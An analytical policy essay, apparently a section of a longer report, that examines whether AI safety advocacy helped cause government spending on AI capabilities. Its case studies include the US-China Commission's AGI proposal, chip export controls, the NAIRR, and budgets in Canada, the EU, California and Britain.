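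The idea for the recommendation came from Kuiken, who told Axios (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table" with his fellow commissioners. In a ChinaTalk podcast interview about a year after the recommendation, *The China Commission's Report*, he said that two colleagues, Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, had worked on it with him. Kuiken had been a national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, the defence contractor.

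Ball suspected that a few people had inserted the text late to see how the public would react. He found "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere else in the nearly 800 pages. The version he quoted also shows signs of haste. It says AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, which the commission later corrected to "surpass". Cleveland did not mention AGI when she presented the report. This evidence doesn't prove Ball's theory, but it does mean that the beliefs of three commissioners probably explain the proposal better than the commission's year of hearings and research does.

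That research gives the proposal little support. In the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission's staff found that China was advancing rapidly in AI but having "mixed success". The United States led in AI models and total computing power, and the United States and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. The chapter describes Chinese plans for economic growth, military systems and self-sufficiency, but offers no evidence of a Chinese project to build AGI. Yet on the day the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*).

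Critics compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians campaigned on a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. They also found references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, which suggests that nobody who knew much about AI had checked the draft. That mistake does not show that the draft was wrong about what China is doing.

A better defence of the commissioners is that their evidence may be secret, since they received classified briefings and the report has a classified annex. But Kuiken's own argument did not depend on intelligence. He told Axios that the US should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence community to discover that China was further ahead than expected. This precautionary argument would justify the same programme whatever the evidence showed, because even signs that China was behind could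 be taken to mean that it was hiding its progress.

Later assessments have not confirmed Helberg's claim. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that participants in discussions about AGI and global risk warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race to AGI. They thought China was putting more weight on spreading AI through existing industries under a policy called "AI Plus". They also worried that the two countries' different paths, combined with secrecy, could lead one to misread the other.

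### *Situational Awareness* and the safety community

The argument that safety advocates helped to cause the recommendation rests mainly on one essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, five months before the commission's report. Aschenbrenner extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to AGI by about 2027, and argued that AI systems would then automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China would steal the results. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, in a project he compared to the Manhattan Project.

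Aschenbrenner had strong ties to people who work on AI risk. At OpenAI he had belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than humans. Before that he had worked for a philanthropic fund linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. His essay includes a long chapter on how hard it is to control superintelligence. He shared the safety community's beliefs about how powerful AI would become and how dangerous it could be, but many in that community rejected his conclusion that the United States had to win.

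The essay reached influential readers. Ivanka Trump recommended it on X in September 2024, and Ball discussed it in his response to the commission as the best-known argument for treating AGI infrastructure like the Manhattan Project. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for AI for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream. This suggests that he helped spread the idea, but that Washington would probably have heard it from somebody else had he not written about it.

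### Timing and documents

One can judge whether the essay, or safety advocacy more broadly, caused the recommendation by asking whether it came early enough to have an influence, whether documents show signs of its influence, and whether other causes would have led to the recommendation anyway.

Aschenbrenner's essay appeared early enough to influence the wording. The commissioners' report is current to 11 October 2024, four months after the essay and about two weeks after Ivanka Trump's post. But Helberg had already co-chaired the hearing recorded in the commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) on 1 February 2024, four months before the essay. So Aschenbrenner could have influenced the choice of AGI as the goal, but he can't have caused the commission's interest in an AI contest with China.

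Older warnings had more time to influence policy. On the morning of 6 December 2023, Schumer held a Senate forum on the long-term risks of AI. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, said its purpose was to prevent "doomsday scenarios". That afternoon he opened another forum, on national security, which began with promoting innovation and competing with the Chinese government, according to Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Schumer called it a "Sputnik moment" that showed why Congress should invest in AI.

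Schumer appointed Kuiken to the commission, so the first forum may have influenced the AGI proposal, but it is at least as plausible that the second forum did. Senators could hear the case for caution and the case for competition on the same day, so a politician who came away wanting to beat China did not necessarily get that idea from the people warning about catastrophe.

The documents offer almost no evidence that the recommendation came from Aschenbrenner's essay. The recommendation cites no source and contains none of the ideas that would identify the essay as its source, such as a date of 2027, automated AI research or the theft of model secrets. The two share the Manhattan Project comparison and the goal of reaching AGI first, but both ideas were already circulating. Kuiken did not mention the essay in his interviews with Axios and ChinaTalk, but this is only weak evidence against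 a link because Axios condensed its interview.

A clearer connection between safety money and the commission runs through CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, then the leading funder of AI safety. A CSET witness testified about Chinese AI investment, commercial development and governance to the panel that Helberg co-chaired. The commission's staff drew on that hearing for their chapter, so if the testimony influenced the report, it probably contributed to the sober account of China's AI industry, which gives the AGI proposal little support.

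Kuiken's reasons for backing the project are better documented than what he read. At the report's release he said that if China built AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", according to The Washington Times (2024). When Axios asked him whether humans might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks "along the way" but shifted to who would own it: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." His answer illustrates the fear-of-a-rival route, because he had heard the warning about loss of control and treated it as a problem to deal with during the race. But he was replying to a reporter's question, and he never gave loss of control as a reason for the project. The exchange therefore shows that the warning failed to restrain him, but it doesn't show that the warning motivated him.

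Safety advocates did not ask for the project, and some attacked it the day after it was proposed. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024), a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, called an AGI race "a suicide race". His opposition matters for any estimate of the movement's total effect, because advocates who helped make AGI seem important were also among the first to argue against a national programme to build it.

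### An argument among effective altruists

The recommendation started an argument on an online effective altruism forum. One participant wrote that "we contributed to this", arguing that many important people had read Aschenbrenner and that the groundwork had been laid before his essay. A second asked whether the community had made him write his chapter on defeating China the way he did, and said most effective altruists opposed provoking a war between great powers. The first replied that Aschenbrenner would probably not have written the essay without the community's ideas and mentors. The second accepted much of that, but compared it to blaming physicists in general for the atomic bomb because the bomb could not have existed without physics.

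They were partly answering different questions: whether the community deserves blame, which depends on what its members intended and could foresee, and whether it contributed, which depends on what would have happened without it. A mentor who opposed an arms race may have helped cause one without deserving blame. Even the causal question is too broad for a funder deciding what to pay for next, because no grant can create or abolish the whole community. The funder needs to know the effect of one more campaign or fellowship, and the existence of one Aschenbrenner among many hundreds of people with similar training is little evidence of that effect.

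A harsher critic in the same discussion called the outcome predictable because, as Landau-Taylor had argued, the warnings had advertised the technology. An opponent asked whether he was supposed to lie. He added that many people in the movement had deliberately kept quiet about AI's power, and he doubted their silence had helped, since anyone can see that AI is powerful once it starts to work.

That last point is a good argument about the long run but a weaker one about timing. Governments would eventually have noticed advanced AI without a warning, but a warning that brings an AGI project forward by two years could still do serious harm, just as one that brings safety rules forward by two years could do a lot of good. By November 2024, though, ChatGPT was almost two years old and AI companies were openly describing AGI as their goal. Kuiken told Axios that AGI seemed to be "the direction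 that everyone is headed". A warning from outside the industry probably had a much smaller marginal effect by then than it would have had in 2014.

### Firms and China hawks

The main rival explanation is that companies and people who favoured a harder line on China produced the race narrative, and would have done so without the safety movement. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* points to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission warned that America would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade unless it acted. Schmidt then co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project with Yll Bajraktari, who told the Senate's AI forums in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* that the organisation existed to strengthen American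 competitiveness. The 2021 warning came more than a year before ChatGPT and three years before Aschenbrenner's essay.

The connection to the AGI proposal is also more direct. According to the AI Now Institute, Helberg co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together technology executives and members of Congress and first met in March 2023 to counter Chinese influence on the American technology industry. Well over a year before *Situational Awareness* was published, he was already organising around competition with China and advising a defence contractor's chief executive. There is no comparable record linking him, Kuiken or Sims to a safety organisation.

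This explanation is also incomplete, because for most of the period AI Now covers, companies used the race with China to fight regulation. AI Now's examples are a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. Meta spent more than $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft. A company can want fewer rules without wanting a government AGI programme, especially one that would give the Pentagon priority over the company's customers. AI Now argues that the aims changed around 2023, when the race became an argument for direct investment, subsidies and export controls as well as deregulation.

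Some of the events usually cited as evidence also happened too late to have caused the recommendation. OpenAI published a blueprint calling for more government funding in the week before the commission's report came out, but the report's text had been finished for a month. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Scale AI bought in January 2025, under the words "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement shows what the company wanted from the new administration, but it is not evidence of what persuaded Kuiken the year before.

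Some in the hawkish camp did not want the project either. In March 2025, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, joined Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, in arguing against a Manhattan Project for superhuman AI, as TechCrunch reported. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed that US leadership in AGI was vital, but thought the Apollo moon programme, which involved the whole of society, was a better model than a narrow weapons project.

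Fear of China would almost certainly have been enough to make this commission recommend something ambitious on AI, since its job is to examine the risks China poses. That fear makes it harder to explain why the commission chose AGI specifically. The 2021 commission wrote about leadership in AI generally, and the idea of one decisive system that a country can "acquire" comes partly from decades of writing about superintelligence, much of it by people worried about safety. By 2024, though, the commissioners could have taken that idea directly from OpenAI. Safety writers probably contributed indirectly to the concept and only slightly to the decision.

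The decision has mattered less than its critics feared. When Kuiken said in the ChinaTalk interview that the commission had been ahead of the curve, the host replied that no government action had been needed, because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job. The White House also compared President Trump's Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that project uses AI in government science and is not the AGI programme the commissioners described. It would be a mistake to attribute $30 billion of capability spending to the safety movement because of this recommendation, since Congress has not appropriated the money and the movement probably did not cause the proposal.

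### Existential risk as a case for military AI

AI Now researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make a different accusation in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that talk of existential risk helps to justify the faster adoption of military AI, which would hold even if no safety advocate ever asked for a race. Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the wartime atomic project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. In Starr's approach, engineers estimate the harm a technology might do, and society decides through its democratic institutions how much of that harm to accept. For nuclear power he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which would give engineers a fixed number to design for.

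Nobody has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organisations instead invoke two enormous but speculative losses, defeat by China and human extinction. Next to losses of that size, a targeting system that sometimes misidentifies people can look worth accepting to stay ahead. They also accuse the AI safety field of borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from established engineering and weakening their meaning, so that a system can appear to have passed tests it never underwent.

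The mechanism is plausible, and at least one safety-minded figure has reasoned in a similar way. The AI Now Institute notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the danger of authoritarian states gaining military dominance through AI as a reason to accelerate American leadership. But Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so his statement supports the industry explanation about as well as it supports the charge against safety advocates. Khlaaf and Myers West also group laboratories with campaigners, some of whom want the laboratories to stop.

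The commission's proposal fits poorly with their argument. It was the most prominent call for an AGI race in Washington, yet its text doesn't mention extinction, and Kuiken and Helberg argued for it by citing only China. Evidence that concern about existential risk had an additional effect would be a case in which defence officials gave it as a reason for accepting a less reliable system or buying more of one.

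### Szilárd's warning

People on both sides of this argument cite the physicist Leo Szilárd, who feared the atomic bomb and helped start the programme that built it. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting that Germany was already interested. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and in July 1945 Szilárd organised a petition to restrain the use of the American one against Japan.

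This case is well documented, because Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and Roosevelt's reply both survive. The immediate result was a committee and $6,000 for experiments. The project that eventually cost about $2 billion began in earnest only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and America had entered the war, so the letter alone did not produce the large budget.

The analogy has limits. Szilárd asked the government to speed up research, so he resembles Aschenbrenner far more than Tegmark. He was writing weeks before a world war, about a technology that no company was racing to sell. He had also tried to keep the research quiet. Early in 1939 he asked other physicists to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but a French team published anyway. That failure supports the effective altruist who doubted that keeping quiet would have helped. Secrecy about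 AI is no longer conceivable, whereas it was at least conceivable among a few dozen physicists.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. Safety-minded people had more influence on these controls than on the AGI proposal. Researchers at CSET had argued since 2020 for limiting China's access to chip-making equipment, and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in the White House before the controls came in. Amodei has called for stronger controls. Some effective altruists celebrated the policy as a success for their movement.

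Supporters of chip export controls argue that training advanced AI takes large numbers of chips that only a few firms can make, so a government that controls the supply can slow a rival without spending much itself. If the leading country has a longer lead, it can use some of that time to work on safety. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, which may one day help to verify an international agreement.

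Industry profits explain the export controls less well. According to the AI Now Institute, the controls closed a huge market to American hardware companies and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. AI laboratories may gain when Chinese competitors lack chips, but the chip makers lobbied against the rules. The influence of China hawks is still enough to explain the controls. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, and the 2021 commission under Schmidt had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The safety community probably had more effect on the design of the 2022 rules, and perhaps their timing, than on whether Washington would try to hold back Chinese technology.

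Some effective altruists think the export controls were a mistake. One called them a declaration of hostility and argued that people who wanted to prevent an arms race could not have supported a worse policy. He pointed out that two economies that depend on each other have a lot to lose from a conflict, and that cutting the ties between them gives them less to lose by racing. Another wrote that the celebration of the controls helped convince him that the movement's future work on AI policy would probably do net harm, though he was influenced more by the collapse of FTX, the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism.

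Supporters of the controls partly acknowledge the problem. Kuiken, who wants stricter enforcement, told ChinaTalk to expect "a cycle of measures and countermeasures". China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths, which disrupted Western car factories, were one countermeasure. On the same podcast Leland Miller, another commissioner, complained that industry uses the fear of provoking China to argue against controls. Effective altruists who worry about provoking China can make the same argument as chip sellers, though for different reasons.

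### What the controls did to Chinese chip funding

If the controls made China spend more public money on chips, that spending counts too, because it adds to the world's AI capability just as US government spending on capabilities does.

Chinese leaders have said that outside pressure is one of their reasons for pursuing technological self-reliance. In March 2023, five months after the controls, the State Council declared that global competition and external "containment" made it necessary to move faster, according to the commission staff's chapter on technology. This is better documentary evidence than any in the AGI case. Cleveland told the press that China's industrial strategy was meant to insulate the country from export controls and sanctions.

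But the policy is much older than the controls. The same chapter traces China's state drives for home-grown technology from the Mao era, through national research programmes begun in 1986 and 1997, to a 2006 long-term plan that set targets for research spending and patents. In 2015 the "Made in China 2025" programme set a target of 40% for the domestic share of mobile phone chips. In 2018 a state newspaper published a list of 35 "chokepoint" technologies that China needed to master, including chipmaking machines. Much of this happened before the United States imposed serious restrictions, so the "containment" that officials often cite cannot be the whole reason for the policy.

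By one rough estimate, the 2022 export controls added about 44 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, to China's main state chip fund. The fund's first phase, in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan of registered capital. The second, in 2019, had about 204 billion, an increase of 47%. The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion, an increase of 69%. Another 47% increase would have brought the third phase to about 300 billion yuan, which is 44 billion less than it had.

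This estimate is very crude. It compares two growth rates, and China might have expanded the fund faster anyway because its leaders wanted new sources of growth as the property market collapsed. The second phase also followed the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei, so the comparison may understate the total effect of American pressure. The fund does not include tax breaks, cheap loans or local subsidies, and much of its money supports ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The true effect could plausibly be zero or several times $6 billion.

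Any increase in Chinese spending caused by the controls has to be weighed against their effect of denying Chinese laboratories the best chips. DeepSeek complicated this assessment in January 2025 by matching a leading OpenAI model at what it said was a fraction of the cost. The Diplomat questioned how well the controls worked in light of this, while Amodei saw it as a reason to tighten them. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" for an administration considering tighter controls. Since observers drew such different conclusions from the same event, they are unlikely to agree on how much AI progress the controls prevented.

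The controls may also have affected budgets elsewhere. Nvidia, which lost Chinese sales, has been encouraging other governments to buy their own AI infrastructure, which it calls "sovereign AI". The European Commission has announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. The AI Now Institute sees Nvidia's campaign mainly as a way to reduce the company's dependence on a few giant cloud companies, and European governments had their own reasons to want independence from American technology. So the controls can explain some of Nvidia's campaign, but probably very little of the €20 billion.

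## Case evidence on budgets that fund safety and computing power together

The AGI proposal included no safety funding, and the export controls affected budgets only indirectly. Other AI policies fund safety and compute in a single bill or announcement, so one can often see how much each part received and who asked for it. The best-documented American example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives university researchers and students access to computing power, data and AI models.

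### From a university request to a $2.6 billion plan

The idea for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) came from universities. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, the co-directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), were among the first to call for it, in 2019, according to HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the federal body chaired by Eric Schmidt, adopted the idea in March 2020. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) asked Congress for $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot.

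The commissioners argued for the NAIRR mostly as a way to widen access. Companies had the chips and the large datasets, and few academics could afford the hundreds of thousands of dollars that building a leading model could cost. The commissioners used the race narrative in their covering letter, where they wrote that they wanted to help the United States "win the AI competition". They did not mention loss of control when arguing for the NAIRR.

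They did ask for some safety work. Two of their six research priorities were machine learning that holds up in adverse conditions and better ways of testing AI systems. They also wanted $50 million of about $1.1 billion in proposed increases to go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards. But one reason they gave for the NIST money was that national testing standards would build the confidence needed to speed up AI adoption.

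The commission's fifteen members included the chief executive of Oracle and the head of Amazon's cloud business, whose companies sell the kind of computing the NAIRR would need. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, had the clearest ties to AI safety funders. He could have been influential even as one member of fifteen, but the proposal already had university backing and suited the cloud companies.

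Late in 2020 Congress set up the NAIRR Task Force to plan the resource. Its report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million each. The full $2.6 billion averages $433 million a year, about 17 times what the commissioners had requested for the first year.

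This growth is hard to blame on the AI safety campaigns of 2023. The task force began work in June 2021 and published its plan in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. The task force based the budget on the recent cost of advanced computing and the number of researchers who would use it. "Trustworthy AI" was one of the plan's four goals, and the plan listed AI safety among several fields that would benefit, but its summary budget has no line for safety research.

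### The pilot and what replaced it

In October 2023, nine months after the task force published its plan, President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to launch a NAIRR pilot within 90 days (McKenzie 2024, *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*). If warnings about AI helped produce the order, they probably also helped start the pilot sooner.

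The sums were small, though. NSF funded the pilot from its existing budget and company donations. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) puts federal funding at $30 million. Microsoft offered $20 million of computing credits, Nvidia $30 million of support, and OpenAI up to $1 million of credits. Much of the computing came from existing machines, including Summit, a supercomputer that the Department of Energy kept running for several months past its planned closure. Attributing the full $30 million to safety advocacy would therefore overstate the new spending on capabilities, since some of it only redirected computer time from other sciences.

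The pilot did give safety work some priority. Its first call for projects favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, alongside health, the environment and infrastructure. Two years later, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlighted five projects. One tested whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code, and another was a facility for studying how language models process information internally. The others dealt with crop pests, cancer treatment and how well AI can untie knots. These five projects are not a reliable guide to the share of the NAIRR's computing that goes to safety, because NSF chose them as showcases from the work of more than 600 research teams.

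President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but his administration kept the NAIRR, the computing programme the order had launched. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. When NSF invited bids in September 2025 to run the permanent version, it cited American research capability and global leadership in AI. A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, awarding it $35 million over five years, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). Bruch lists AI interpretability, security and trust among the NAIRR's goals, and quotes the centre's deputy director on how well the programme fits Trump's Genesis Mission for AI in science.

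The award pays for coordination, training and a website, not computing power. At $7 million a year, it is only about an eighth of the $55 million to $65 million that the task force wanted for the same work. In the summer of 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of regional AI computing hubs. The states, universities, companies and philanthropists in each hub are expected to contribute resources to build and run the machines, while NSF pays for coordination and training. The federal government has continued the NAIRR while spending far less than $2.6 billion on it.

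Congress may still put the resource into law. In April 2026 four senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, and the Office of Senator Todd Young promised in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026) that the bill would help make AI safer and more trustworthy. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) does not contain the word "safety". Its stated purposes are to advance AI research, including research that uses AI, and to train workers. The bill names no dollar amount and reserves no share of the computing for safety research, so a future director could give safety researchers half the computing time or none.

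The bill also encourages researchers to release software they develop with the resource as open source. Supporters such as the AI Alliance, an international group that promotes open AI, argue that this openness improves safety as well as competition. Open-source release also lets anyone, including a rival laboratory, use a capability advance that the programme has paid for.

### AI Now's objection

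The AI Now Institute opposed the NAIRR in a joint submission with the Data & Society Research Institute, summarised in its *Democratize AI?* (2021). It argued that the government could realistically build the resource soon only by licensing infrastructure from the largest technology companies, which would strengthen the companies whose power the programme was meant to reduce. It also complained that the proposal encouraged a "tech cold war" story that suited technology companies and defence contractors and lacked good evidence. These objections had little to do with extinction.

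AI Now was only partly right about licensing. All six computing systems in the early pilot belonged to national laboratories or university centres, so the government had an alternative to licensing. But the donations from Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI gave researchers a reason to learn those companies' tools and gave the companies a reason to support the programme.

The cold-war complaint fits the later politics better. At a House hearing on the pilot in February 2024, Representative Mike Collins warned that "our adversaries are not waiting for us" and described China's national AI policy. Two years later, Senator Young began his statement in a press release by saying that the United States could not cede leadership in AI to China. If AI Now is right, some of the causation runs in the opposite direction from the backfire worry, because a programme that began as a way to help universities needs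 votes every year and its supporters spread the race narrative to win them.

### Safety advocates who asked for compute

Safety-minded people actively supported the computing money. CSET's Dakota Cary told the task force that the NAIRR should support research into the safety and security of AI. In the same comment, Cary asked for enough computing power for some doctoral-level researchers to match what companies used to train their largest models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was an outside participant in Stanford HAI's blueprint, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021). At the 2024 hearing, he suggested reserving part of the resource for a few very large projects each year so that researchers would not run into computing limits.

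Both proposals have a good safety argument, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models, and academics who can't run such models can't check what companies say about them. But large projects are also the most likely to advance capabilities. Spreading the same computing power across 900 small teams would do less for frontier AI and probably less for research on its dangers. The purpose of the large projects matters more than their size, and the current bill lets officials decide that purpose.

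The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group concerned with loss of control, endorsed the 2026 Senate bill. Its director, Daniel Colson, said the bill would provide more resources for independent testing of models and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The other six endorsers named in Young's press release were Indiana University, an AI consulting company and four groups with broader interests in technology or business.

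The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists three endorsers of the House version: an engineers' association, a technology trade group and SeedAI, which promotes wider access to AI. The committee passed the bill without a safety organisation on that list. Colson's support may have helped in the Senate, but there is little sign that the computing power depended on it.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for AI regulation, went further in adopting the language of competitiveness. In an April 2025 article, it argued for research into explainability, the study of how an AI system reaches its decisions. It opened with military AI and the growing prospect of "disruptive superintelligence", then said that better explainability would lead to more capable systems that serve America's economy and national security. It asked Congress to make the NAIRR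 permanent and fully funded, and the administration to make explainability a research priority.

The article's title calls the NAIRR a "force-multiplier" because $30 million of federal money attracted donations from industry. The three donations with stated amounts total $51 million, or $1.70 for every federal dollar. This ratio is misleading as a measure of leverage because it counts all the computing, not only the part used for safety research. Microsoft and Nvidia might also have given universities some of these credits without a national programme.

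The Center for AI Policy's earlier publication, *Decoding AI Decision-Making* (2024), came closer to promoting AI. It begins by predicting that AI will soon let nations, companies and individuals "dominate those without it". The rest argues for caution, particularly about machines that decide whom to kill, but an official who read only the first sentence would have a good reason to buy more AI.

Other groups made similar arguments early in 2025, after Trump had made AI dominance official policy and asked the public for ideas for an action plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote that the country must stay at the forefront of AI while keeping powerful systems under human control. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2025) warned about AI-enabled attacks and advised on how to retain a strategic advantage. Both organisations quoted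 or restated the president's policy. The timing suggests that advocates were adapting their language to a goal the government already had, so their submissions can't explain why it adopted that goal.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, included some of what advocates had asked for. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed its support for testing and its new research programmes on understanding and controlling AI systems. But the plan also assigned the government's AI testing centre to evaluate frontier models from China. This gave a safety institution a role in the competition between the two countries, although testing Chinese models does not make American models more powerful.

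Safety advocacy could also increase capability spending indirectly, through the success of the research it promotes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* repeats a warning from NSCAI's final report that if people see AI systems as unreliable, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. If that's true, successful safety research will attract capability funding even if nobody mentions China or extinction. This isn't necessarily a bad result, because the extra systems would be better understood. But an evaluator who looks only for officials who were frightened into spending could miss part of the effect.

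### The Senate's $32 billion

The largest sum in any of these packages was at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI research and development. Chuck Schumer and three other senators (Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young) called for it in May 2024 in a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The roadmap followed nine Senate forums that Schumer led between September and December 2023, including those on doomsday scenarios and national security.

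In the roadmap, the senators proposed funding for the NAIRR, AI in science and advanced chips, as well as for NIST's testing work and the new US AI Safety Institute. They did not divide the $32 billion among these purposes, so the safety share is unknown. Two months earlier, Congress had provided up to $10 million for the institute.

Although the senators asked for $32 billion after warnings about catastrophe, they took the figure from NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021. The commissioners had proposed doubling non-defence AI research funding each year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. In a 2020 memo, they had already asked for $2 billion as the first of several increases, on the grounds that American research funding was falling behind.

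The forums may still have helped by reminding senators of the old $32 billion figure. But crediting the safety movement with this effect would require evidence that the session on catastrophe did more to promote the figure than the sessions on innovation and national security, and the roadmap provides none. Congress never appropriated the $32 billion, so any induced spending is a small fraction of that amount. The NAIRR proposal did survive, and Young, Heinrich and Rounds took it up again in 2026.

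### Brussels, Ottawa and Sacramento

Warnings about extinction and offers of computing power came closest together in Europe, but there was almost no new money. In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted a statement signed by leading AI researchers and company heads that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few minutes later, she announced that European start-ups would be able to train AI models on the EU's supercomputers.

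She presented access to the machines as a way for start-ups to benefit from Europe's lead in supercomputing, not as protection against extinction. It belonged to a separate part of her argument, about guiding innovation. The EU had set up its joint supercomputing programme in 2018 and had already paid for the computers, though the speech may have moved some computing time from other sciences to AI. In 2024 European governments changed the programme's rules so that it could also buy machines designed for AI. That change did create new capability spending, but the aim of helping start-ups is enough to explain it.

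Canada's 2024 budget is the clearest example of a large imbalance between funding for computing power and funding for safety. It included C$2 billion for computing power, C$200 million for AI start-ups, C$100 million to help smaller firms develop and use AI, and C$50 million for workers whose jobs AI might disrupt. It also provided C$50 million for a new AI safety institute and C$5.1 million for an office to enforce a proposed AI law. Funding for computing power was about 36 times the combined funding for the institute and the office. If the two business programmes also count as capability spending, the ratio is almost 42.

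The government's main reasons were jobs, productivity and keeping Canadian researchers and companies in the country. It would probably have funded a compute programme for these reasons even if nobody had warned about catastrophe. The case is less clear than the NAIRR, however, because Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and one of the best-known people warning about human extinction from AI, had urged Ottawa early in 2024 to build a public supercomputer costing about C$1 billion. He wanted Canada to have computing that did not depend on foreign companies.

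Bengio was also one of the most famous AI researchers in Canada, and universities and companies wanted the same funding, so his request would probably have carried weight even if he had never mentioned extinction. But if his support made the C$2 billion even 3 percentage points more likely, it added C$60 million in expected capability spending, more than the whole safety institute received. Safety advocates therefore have good reason to ask for conditions on compute funding before endorsing it.

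In California, campaigners and legislators combined safety rules and public computing power in one bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and it proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, and Economic Security California Action, which wanted public alternatives to private computing. Because a safety organisation formally backed the bill, its share of responsibility for the computing proposal is easier to establish here.

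Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but a year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and assigned a group of experts to design it and report by the start of 2027. The group can start work only once the legislature appropriates money for it, and the law appropriates none. The safety rules don't depend on that funding, so if the legislature never pays for the cluster, SB 53 will have produced safety regulation but no public computing power.

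### Britain's taskforce

Britain's plans to fund computing power for AI began before the campaign to prevent human extinction from AI became prominent. In March 2023, following an independent review of the country's computing needs, the government announced about £900 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and a national AI Research Resource. On 24 April it added £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after large general-purpose AI models like those behind ChatGPT. The taskforce was supposed to build "sovereign" capability, help public services use the technology and keep Britain competitive, though ministers also promised that the AI would be safe and reliable.

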